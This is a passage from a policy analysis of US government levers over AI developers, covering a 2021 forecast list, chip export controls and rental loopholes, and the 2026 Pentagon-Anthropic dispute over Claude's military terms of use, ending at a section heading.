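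Even if the companies did pause, the effect may be small. One objection to the NSA's plans, made in the headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), is that nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics. A foreign laboratory could still find the same weaknesses while three American companies paused. The pause may also slow down people who need to know which systems to replace. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry and independent experts argued that controls on this research would harm national security. A short delay could still be worthwhile if banks and governments used it to move to newer encryption, which the discoveries don't affect.

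The "born secret" doctrine is the most drastic lever on the list. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private researcher produced it without government money. Fischer and colleagues thought an AI version very unlikely, because many lawyers would consider it unconstitutional, companies might leave the country, and the chip supply chain runs through many other countries. Requiring a security clearance for AI work on encryption would be a much smaller step in this direction, since it would restrict who may do certain research without automatically classifying a whole field.

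### Antitrust and the Defense Production Act

Antitrust law gives the government power over large technology companies, since a court can order a monopolist to sell part of its business. Fischer and colleagues thought officials might use this power for security purposes by breaking up firms to encourage innovation, treating a firm leniently if it helped the military, or merely threatening a case, but they rated such uses unlikely. A federal judge has to find that a settlement is in the public interest before approving it, and it was unclear whether security counted toward that.

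The biggest cases since then have been about competition. In August 2024 a judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, in a case that began before the list came out. A year later he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In 2025 the Justice Department dropped a proposal to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, because it was worried about unintended consequences for AI. The best evidence of a security motive comes from a related industry. In 2025 the department settled its case against Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks, and intelligence officials reportedly favoured the deal because it would create a stronger rival to China's Huawei. Fischer and colleagues had described this kind of leniency towards a useful firm as one possibility.

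The 2021 paper was less accurate about the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies supply goods and services for national defence. It said it was difficult to imagine why or how the government would apply the act to AI at that time, although the act might help to secure specialised chips. In October 2023 President Biden used the act to make developers report on training runs above a compute threshold and share the results of safety tests.

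Fischer and colleagues identified the statute that Biden later used, but they saw it as a way to get things such as chips or experts' services, while he used it to get information. When they sorted the levers by purpose, they listed only research funding as a way for the government to learn about AI research. Hood's scheme, which separates acting on the world from finding out about it, would have helped here. Someone who asks whether each legal power could also compel a report would arrive quite quickly at the 2023 order.

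### Judging the forecasts

Four of the ten ratings were conditional. Fischer and colleagues thought screening, the Defense Production Act and a "born secret" law unlikely unless security concerns rose substantially, and wide use of secrecy orders highly unlikely outside a security crisis. They didn't say how likely each lever would be if concern did rise, or how much concern would be enough. Once concern has risen, such a forecast can't be proved wrong, whether or not the government uses the lever.

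The condition was clearly met for screening. In 2021 there was hardly any AI research that the government would have wanted to suppress. By late 2026 companies were finding flaws in encryption that banks and governments rely on, and the NSA had issued a public warning. The condition was probably also met for the Defense Production Act. By October 2023 officials were worried that new models could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and Biden's order applied to models that could pose a serious risk to security. It would be unfair to mark the Act's rating as wrong, but its explanation was poor, since greater concern alone wouldn't have led a reader to expect a reporting rule.

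A rise in concern also wasn't enough by itself to produce a "born secret" law for AI, presumably because the legal and practical objections remained.

The ratings were mostly accurate, but several were easy to get right. Someone who assumed that the government would keep using the levers it already used would have been right about the top four. The forecasts about visa pathways and antitrust took more skill. The order of the list was less reliable. Expanded visa pathways ranked three places above the Defense Production Act, but the government made only modest changes to visas and then added a new barrier, while it used the act on the leading AI developers within three years.

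### Levers the list left out

The 2021 list left out some of the levers that have mattered most since. It covered only domestic levers, which excluded diplomacy, such as persuading the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chip-making machines. It was also limited to formal levers, which excluded voluntary commitments, including the accord that six companies agreed with the White House in 2026. Nor did it cover government buying power, which the Pentagon used that year to shut Anthropic out of its supply chain. International Business Times' *Pentagon Can Keep Anthropic Out Of Its AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the ruling that upheld this decision.

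Informal pressure may be the list's largest omission. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the government has been screening AI models before release while researchers were still debating whether it could screen papers. He didn't name the models or say what authority the government relied on.

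Pressure also helped the government become a shareholder in Intel. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker in return for releasing $8.9 billion in grants that the company had already won, mostly under the CHIPS Act. According to court documents described in *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026), a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, told Intel's finance chief not to think of the offer as a negotiation. The board's minutes record that the terms were unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later.

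Intel's choice resembled xAI's when Apple threatened to remove Grok. If Intel had refused, it could have lost the grants and the administration's goodwill, which Shapiro suggested helped it with customers. Trump had also called for Intel's chief executive to resign earlier that month. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said he couldn't predict the consequences. A shareholder has sued, alleging that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the company negotiated better terms, including immediate payment. A judge was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

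The government has since made shares an open condition of new funding. It took a $150 million stake in xLight, a laser start-up, in December 2025. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent to give seven companies a combined $874 million, including up to $300 million for the chip-maker GlobalFoundries, in return for non-controlling minority stakes. Senator Todd Young, who drafted the foundation of the CHIPS Act, has objected that the law was never meant to let the government take a major stake in a company such as Intel (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*).

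These deals show that a government can get shares in companies that want its money, but not yet that owning the shares changes what the companies make or whom they sell to. A minority shareholder without control has little formal say, and a government can attach conditions to a grant without taking shares. The shares may matter more as a source of revenue, or as a sign that officials will favour the firm. Owning part of a chip company could also make the government less willing to restrict its sales.

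### How quickly the list aged

A researcher writing today would still include the legal powers on the list, several of which date from the 1940s and 1950s. New laws and new uses of existing powers soon followed the list. Congress passed the CHIPS Act seventeen months after publication, and Biden issued his reporting order fourteen months after that. Within about two years, it was no longer true that AI researchers at the leading companies published almost everything.

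Fischer and colleagues anticipated some of this. They suggested that others study testing standards, the terms of government contracts and informal influence, all of which have become more important. They also suggested studying how companies might resist the government. A reader would have been much better prepared by the list and these suggestions together than by the ranking alone.

Even a frequently updated inventory of levers will lag behind events when discussions are secret. Fischer and colleagues relied on public information and on experts. The government and the AI companies kept their discussions about encryption private from the summer of 2026 until December, so an inventory compiled from public sources that autumn would have missed them.

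Inventories would be more useful if they recorded what was stopping the government from using each lever, so that readers could check whether those obstacles remained. For screening, the main obstacles in 2021 were open publication, the number of researchers and disagreement about the danger. In AI research on encryption, all three had weakened by 2026, and outsiders could see the first two weakening well before the NSA's request became public.

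## Export controls on AI chips

The 2021 forecast that the United States would make more use of export controls came true within nineteen months. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, restricted sales to China of the chips used to train AI models and the machines that make those chips. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, calls the policy "a genuine landmark". Officials have since tightened the rules, loosened them and tightened them again, while chip designers and Chinese developers have looked for ways round each version.

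### Why chips offer a lever

Chips are easier to control than the other things an AI developer needs. Researchers carry ideas in their heads, and anyone can copy data in minutes. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them. Very few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers train on, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only firm that can build machines for printing the finest circuits.

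American software and equipment are used in almost every stage of this work, which gives BIS authority over foreign firms too. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad with American technology can need an American licence even if it never enters the United States. BIS can therefore restrict what a Taiwanese factory sends to a Chinese customer, which few other governments could do alone.

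### The performance formula

A rule on chips has to separate restricted chips from ordinary ones. BIS uses a measure now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips usually work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying speed by bit length corrects for this. Nvidia's A100, a leading chip in 2022, performs up to 624 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 624 × 8 = 4,992. At 16 bits it performs up to 312 trillion, which gives the same TPP. The limit was 4,800, so the A100 was 4% over.

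The 2022 restriction applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia lowered the A100's rate from 600 to 400 and sold the result in China as the A800, which could calculate just as fast. It then did much the same with its next chip, the H100, to make the H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, the base for the system that made the company famous in January 2025.

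CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds two mistakes in the 2022 rule. Officials underestimated how far a developer could get by using large numbers of weaker chips, and they relied too much on connection speed, which a manufacturer could understate or leave adjustable after sale. BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* describes. It added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that a firm couldn't escape the limit by selling several small chips in place of a big one. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it had

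- a TPP of 4,800 or more,
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is 32 below the middle threshold of 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, which also passes the last test. But the H20 has faster memory than the H100.

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second at 8 bits | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
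|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 624 | 4,992 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 |

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, matters most when a model is writing text. To produce each word or part of a word, the chip has to read all the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes. For a single user, this limits an H20 to 57 words or parts of words a second, an H100 to 48 and an A100 to 29. The H20 is the best of the three by this measure, although its TPP is only 15% of the H100's. Its advantage shrinks when an operator serves many users at once, because calculation then takes up more of the time.

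TPP was a sensible measure in 2022, when officials were mainly worried about training and training required a great deal of calculation. Since then developers have begun to train models by having them write out long attempts at problems and rewarding the good ones, so fast text generation now helps with training too. Designers can also stay under a threshold by keeping that one number down while improving everything else. BIS would have done better to limit memory bandwidth from the start, though designers would presumably have found something else to improve.

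### Reversals over the H20 and H200

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend the controls to most of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms and controlled the export of some models' weights, the files that contain their parameters. After industry and allies protested, the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS didn't formally rescind the rule until November 2026, and for those eighteen months companies were unsure which parts still applied.

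Policy on the H20 changed faster. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant licences after all. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. By then Chinese officials had questioned Nvidia about supposed security flaws in the H20 and were discouraging companies from buying it.

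In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, this time if the government received a 25% share. The H200's TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. A rule the following month let BIS review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second, adding memory bandwidth to the test. The government arranged to collect its share as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States for inspection.

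These payments do nothing for security, because giving the Treasury a quarter of a chip's price doesn't change the chip's military uses. They also give the government a financial reason to approve sales. The 15% deal was legally doubtful too, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the H200 policy gives China high-end chips it would otherwise lack and is hard to enforce. However, few chips may reach China under the policy. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China by December 2026. Relaxing a control does not always restore trade, particularly if the other government no longer wants its companies to buy.

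### Chips for rent

Chinese companies can train models on rented chips. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company under American sanctions, rented access to A100 chips through third parties. SenseTime, another Chinese company, allegedly used intermediaries to buy restricted parts. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains that the rules covered chip sales but didn't clearly cover renting the same chips through the cloud.

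The House of Representatives passed RASA, a bill to close this gap, on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It would give BIS explicit authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled chips. IAPS supports the idea but thinks the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Renting continued while the Senate considered the bill. In early November, Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers, was reportedly looking to rent Nvidia chips through European neoclouds, which are newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

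On 19 November 2026 the administration issued a new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), without waiting for RASA.

1. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
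2. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, at one data centre or across several that operate as a single network.
3. If a data centre starts supplying that much to such companies after it has received its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence.
4. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

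The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social networks. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the required reports are filed. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a worse status under American export rules.

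The threshold is low by the standards of frontier training. It equals about 758 H200s (12 million divided by the chip's TPP), less than 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster. That many chips could still do useful work, since DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time, which 758 H800s could supply in about five months. A Chinese company could also rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres. This would suit serving users better than training one large model, because training would require the data centres to work together, and the rule would then count them as one.

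The rule attaches conditions to the chips to avoid regulating the rental itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls this "a logical extension of existing controls". Morrison Foerster find some of the bureau's claims contestable, especially about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese customers. RASA would give the government a stronger legal basis.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the new rule on remote access to AI chips but didn't write it. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The agency with legal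 authority over a lever may therefore not be the one that decides to use it, and anyone hoping to influence the next rule needs to know which officials make that decision.

### The defence bill

Congress may soon write some of these controls into law. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three chip measures. The House could vote on it that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to one has a much better chance of becoming law than a separate bill.

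| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines, with 150 days to bring their rules into line |

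The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so.

A statute would make the controls harder to undo. The administration changed its policy on the H20 twice in 1 year without asking Congress, but it couldn't license Blackwell sales during a statutory ban. The 30-day review would also give lawmakers who oppose a sale a new way to influence it. Until now, they could only write letters and hold hearings.

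Lawmakers had little success with this approach in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, who leads the AI Overwatch Act, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the change in 2026 to criticism of Huang and doubts about whether Nvidia had obeyed the rules. Huang had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang says he shared no sensitive information. Prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped smuggle Nvidia products into China, which Megaspeed denies.

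The three measures had been in preparation for months before the scandal, so supporters had drafts ready to attach quickly. In the week of the hearing, Nvidia said it would make neoclouds outside the United States install software that can track its chips for government audits, though the law does not yet require this. Such tracking could also help verify an international agreement.

### Effects on computing capacity

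Export controls on chips directly affect how much computing power Chinese developers have, and affect what their models can do only through that computing power. The two effects need separate evidence.

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders and colleagues compiled public information on 500 large AI computing clusters. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their data and China had 15%. The data covered perhaps 10–20% of the world's total, and owners in China have reason not to disclose their clusters. Chips were also counted by location, so those a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would count as Malaysian. Export controls don't explain the whole gap either, because American companies have spent far more on data centres and would probably have led without the controls.

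Smuggling makes the gap smaller than it appears from legal sales alone. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide that the estimate is closer to an informed guess than a measurement. In July 2025 the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

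For comparison, the head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. If both figures are roughly right, smugglers were supplying China with chips on a similar scale to Huawei. Still, smuggling and renting abroad are evidence that the controls have an effect, because buyers wouldn't go to the trouble if they could order the same chips from Nvidia.

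### Effects on what Chinese models can do

Developers with much less computing than the leaders can be only a fairly short time behind them. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. Suppose it grows by a factor *g* each year, the leaders have *R* times as much computing as the followers, and both know the same methods. The followers' lag in years is then log *R* ÷ log *g*. If *R* is 5 and *g* is 10, the lag is 0.7 years, or about eight months. Halving the followers' computing would raise *R* to 10 and the lag to a year, an increase of less than four months. Faster growth shortens the lag, but each month of lag then represents more progress.

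The tenfold figure is an assumption, and real developers don't all know the same methods. But the result is close to what Epoch AI, a research group, found in January 2026. Epoch compared when American and Chinese models first reached the same score on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since 2023 the Chinese models had been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to fourteen months.

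The lag may now be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months, and Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, says the American lead is growing from between three and six months to nine months. Both pieces appeared within ten days of the remote-access rule taking effect, too soon for the rule to have changed any model, so the nine-month figure is best read as a forecast.

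It will also be hard to say what caused any change. Parekh describes three kinds of American help that Chinese developers relied on: smuggled chips, rented chips, and distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. The US government and American AI companies acted against all three in November 2026, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the chip rules will be only part of the reason.

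Chinese developers themselves say that a shortage of advanced chips holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company, but the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek said in its December 2025 paper on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. This suggests that the controls limit experiments as well as final training runs, because a developer with too few chips serves its customers first.

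Moonshot's estimate is the most specific. The company usually leaves about six months between major releases, and expects that to become twelve or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The estimate comes from unnamed sources, and a company in Moonshot's position might exaggerate to get help from Beijing or to excuse a late product. It also assumes a total loss of access, but the new rule still allows rentals below the threshold and any that BIS licenses. Doubling the time between releases would not necessarily double the lag behind American models, since each release could be a bigger improvement.

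### China's answers

China has a comparable lever in rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, car motors, weapons and chip-making equipment. It refines around 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven of these metals, and within weeks some foreign car factories had to stop work because they lacked magnets. When the United States allowed H20 sales again that July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of a deal over magnets.

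China used the lever more forcefully in October 2025, when it added five more metals to its export controls and claimed authority over foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The United States claims much the same reach through its foreign direct product rule. Days earlier, BIS had extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of the month, each side suspended its new measure for a year. China's export controls had therefore delayed one American restriction and, if Lutnick was right, helped to reverse another.

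In July 2026 Beijing also denounced the American plan to put the three chip bills into the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures over the remote-access rule two days before it took effect (EconoTimes, 2026, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*).

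China is preparing to control exports of AI itself. On 16 October 2026 it published draft controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but could still offer them to foreigners through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk, says that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

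The draft does not restrict remote access, because Chinese companies want foreign customers for their models. The United States is now restricting it to keep Chinese customers from using American chips. The draft should do American developers little harm for now, since the leading models are American, and China's control of rare earths remains the stronger threat.

### Whether the controls are worth it

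Supporters argue that an American lead in chips produces a lead in AI. When BIS revised the rules, commentators at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) called that lead "absolutely essential" and expected the controls to keep changing as companies and governments responded. On this view, a workaround is a reason to update a rule and doesn't show that the controls have failed. A developer that is several months ahead could also use some of that time for safety tests without being overtaken.

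But a lead over China helps with safety only if American developers use it for that purpose, and they are also racing one another. Export controls can reduce how much ground they would lose to China by delaying, but don't ensure that anyone will delay. Players in the game Intelligence Rising never chose to.

Opponents say that the controls cost American companies money and help their Chinese competitors. Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the financial year to January 2025, 13% of its revenue. In its latest quarter it earned $2.4 billion there, all from less advanced chips, and it has told investors to expect nothing from China. ASML, a Dutch company, expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, so the MATCH Act could be expensive for it. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* says that rules on renting chips could also hold back American AI, and asks lawmakers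 to weigh that against the security benefits.

Export controls cost Nvidia less than its Chinese sales suggest. Demand for AI chips has exceeded supply for most of the period, so Nvidia could usually use the same manufacturing capacity to make chips for other customers. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had designed it for China, so the sudden ban in April 2025 was very costly. A stable rule would have hurt Nvidia less than one that changed every few months.

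A more serious objection is that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had pushed China to develop its own chips faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but there is evidence for it. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, more advanced than the 14–16 nanometres at which the American rules were meant to hold China. Huawei is now central to China's plans for AI, and customers that can't buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei instead.

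However, China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry well before 2022, and it discouraged companies from buying the H20 when they were allowed to. Unrestricted sales might therefore have slowed Huawei less than Huang suggests. A shortage of Nvidia chips raises demand for Huawei's, but Huawei also needs factories that can make them, and restrictions on chipmaking machines limit those factories. The machine controls are therefore more important than the attention paid to Nvidia would suggest. If China can get the machines, a ban on chip sales gives Huawei a protected market instead of leaving Chinese developers short of chips.

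There is good evidence that the controls have reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers, and fairly good evidence that this has slowed their development of AI models, probably by months. That delay is a modest result for four years of rule-making if AI develops slowly, but it is valuable if a few months of progress can give a model the ability to break into well-defended networks.

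## The Pentagon's attempt to change Anthropic's terms of use

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to get Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to drop two limits on military use from its terms of use. Anthropic refused, a lever open to any developer that owns its model and can afford to lose the customer. The government threatened to use the Defense Production Act to override the refusal, then used two procurement laws to shut Anthropic out of military work.

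### How the dispute unfolded

The fullest account of the dispute is in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, and a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

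That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address, so a promise to stay within the law wasn't enough. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

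The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in the two uses Anthropic prohibited, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the limits would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do at the time. The argument was mainly about whether a supplier should have any say in how the Pentagon used its product.

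Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or other agencies. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. On 26 February Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

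The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which rent Anthropic the computing power it runs on, are both Pentagon contractors. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic couldn't operate if the two companies obeyed.

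Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for it, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They never reached a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and is eighth of the ten levers on the 2021 list. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes several powers in the act, which differ greatly in how much they let the government demand of a company. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

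- Priority orders, under Title I of the act, put the government at the front of the queue. Anthropic would have to serve the Pentagon before other customers, but with the same product. The government regularly uses this power, including for software.
- Compelled contracts, also under Title I, make a company accept work that it would have turned down.
- Allocation, again under Title I, lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War, but has barely used the power since.
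- Information gathering, under Title VII, makes companies answer questions without making them supply anything.

President Biden's 2023 reporting order used only Title VII. It set the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations and made developers report who held a model's weights and how they protected them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

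Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which is far more coercive. A priority order wouldn't have helped him, because the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted it without the two limits. Whether Title I lets the government demand that depends partly on whether removing contract terms creates a new product. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its usual terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. The Pentagon could argue that it wanted the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of its service and that it doesn't offer anyone Claude without them. Rozenshtein thinks that neither argument is certain to win, but that the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

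Facts that later came out in court also support the government on this point. The military limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. Removing the limits would not have changed the software.

An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would be much closer to demanding a new product. It would resemble the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones. A New York judge rejected one of those attempts, though the FBI was relying on a weaker law. The order might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech if a developer's choices about its model's values count as expression, which courts haven't settled.

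Each side's best argument about the Defense Production Act would have hurt it in the later dispute over exclusion. In that dispute, Anthropic argued that it was not a risk because it had no control over Claude after delivery, which makes the contract terms look separate from the product. The government pointed to restrictions trained into Claude as evidence of risk, which makes an unrestricted Claude look like a new product.

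Most of the Defense Production Act's powers will also lapse unless Congress keeps extending them. When Hegseth made his threat, they were due to expire in September 2026, and the date has since moved to December 2026. If Congress lets them expire, the president will lose the Title I powers and the information-gathering power that Biden used. CFIUS reviews of foreign investment would continue because they rest on a permanent section of the act. A reporting rule based on the act would therefore last only if Congress kept renewing these powers and the president was willing to use them.

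### Two laws for excluding a supplier

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two laws, Section 3252 and Section 4713. The first began as part of a defence bill that Congress passed in 2010, and the second comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon, for its national security systems | The head of a federal agency, for its information technology |
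| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, or afterwards if the need is urgent |
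| Court review | Ordinary federal courts, with limits if the government keeps its reasons secret | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | A judge set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The appeals court upheld it on 25 September 2026 |

Under either law, an agency can refuse to buy from a supplier and can tell its contractors not to use that supplier in their work for the agency. Neither law lets the Pentagon forbid a contractor's unrelated business with Anthropic. The government conceded in court that Hegseth had no statutory basis for that part of his announcement.

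Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one publicly reported use of these powers, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. They knew of no case involving an American company. On 2 March they predicted that the designation would fail in court, because they assumed the Pentagon was relying on section 3252. They were right about that law, but they didn't foresee that the Pentagon would also use section 4713 and its exception for urgent cases.

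### The California ruling

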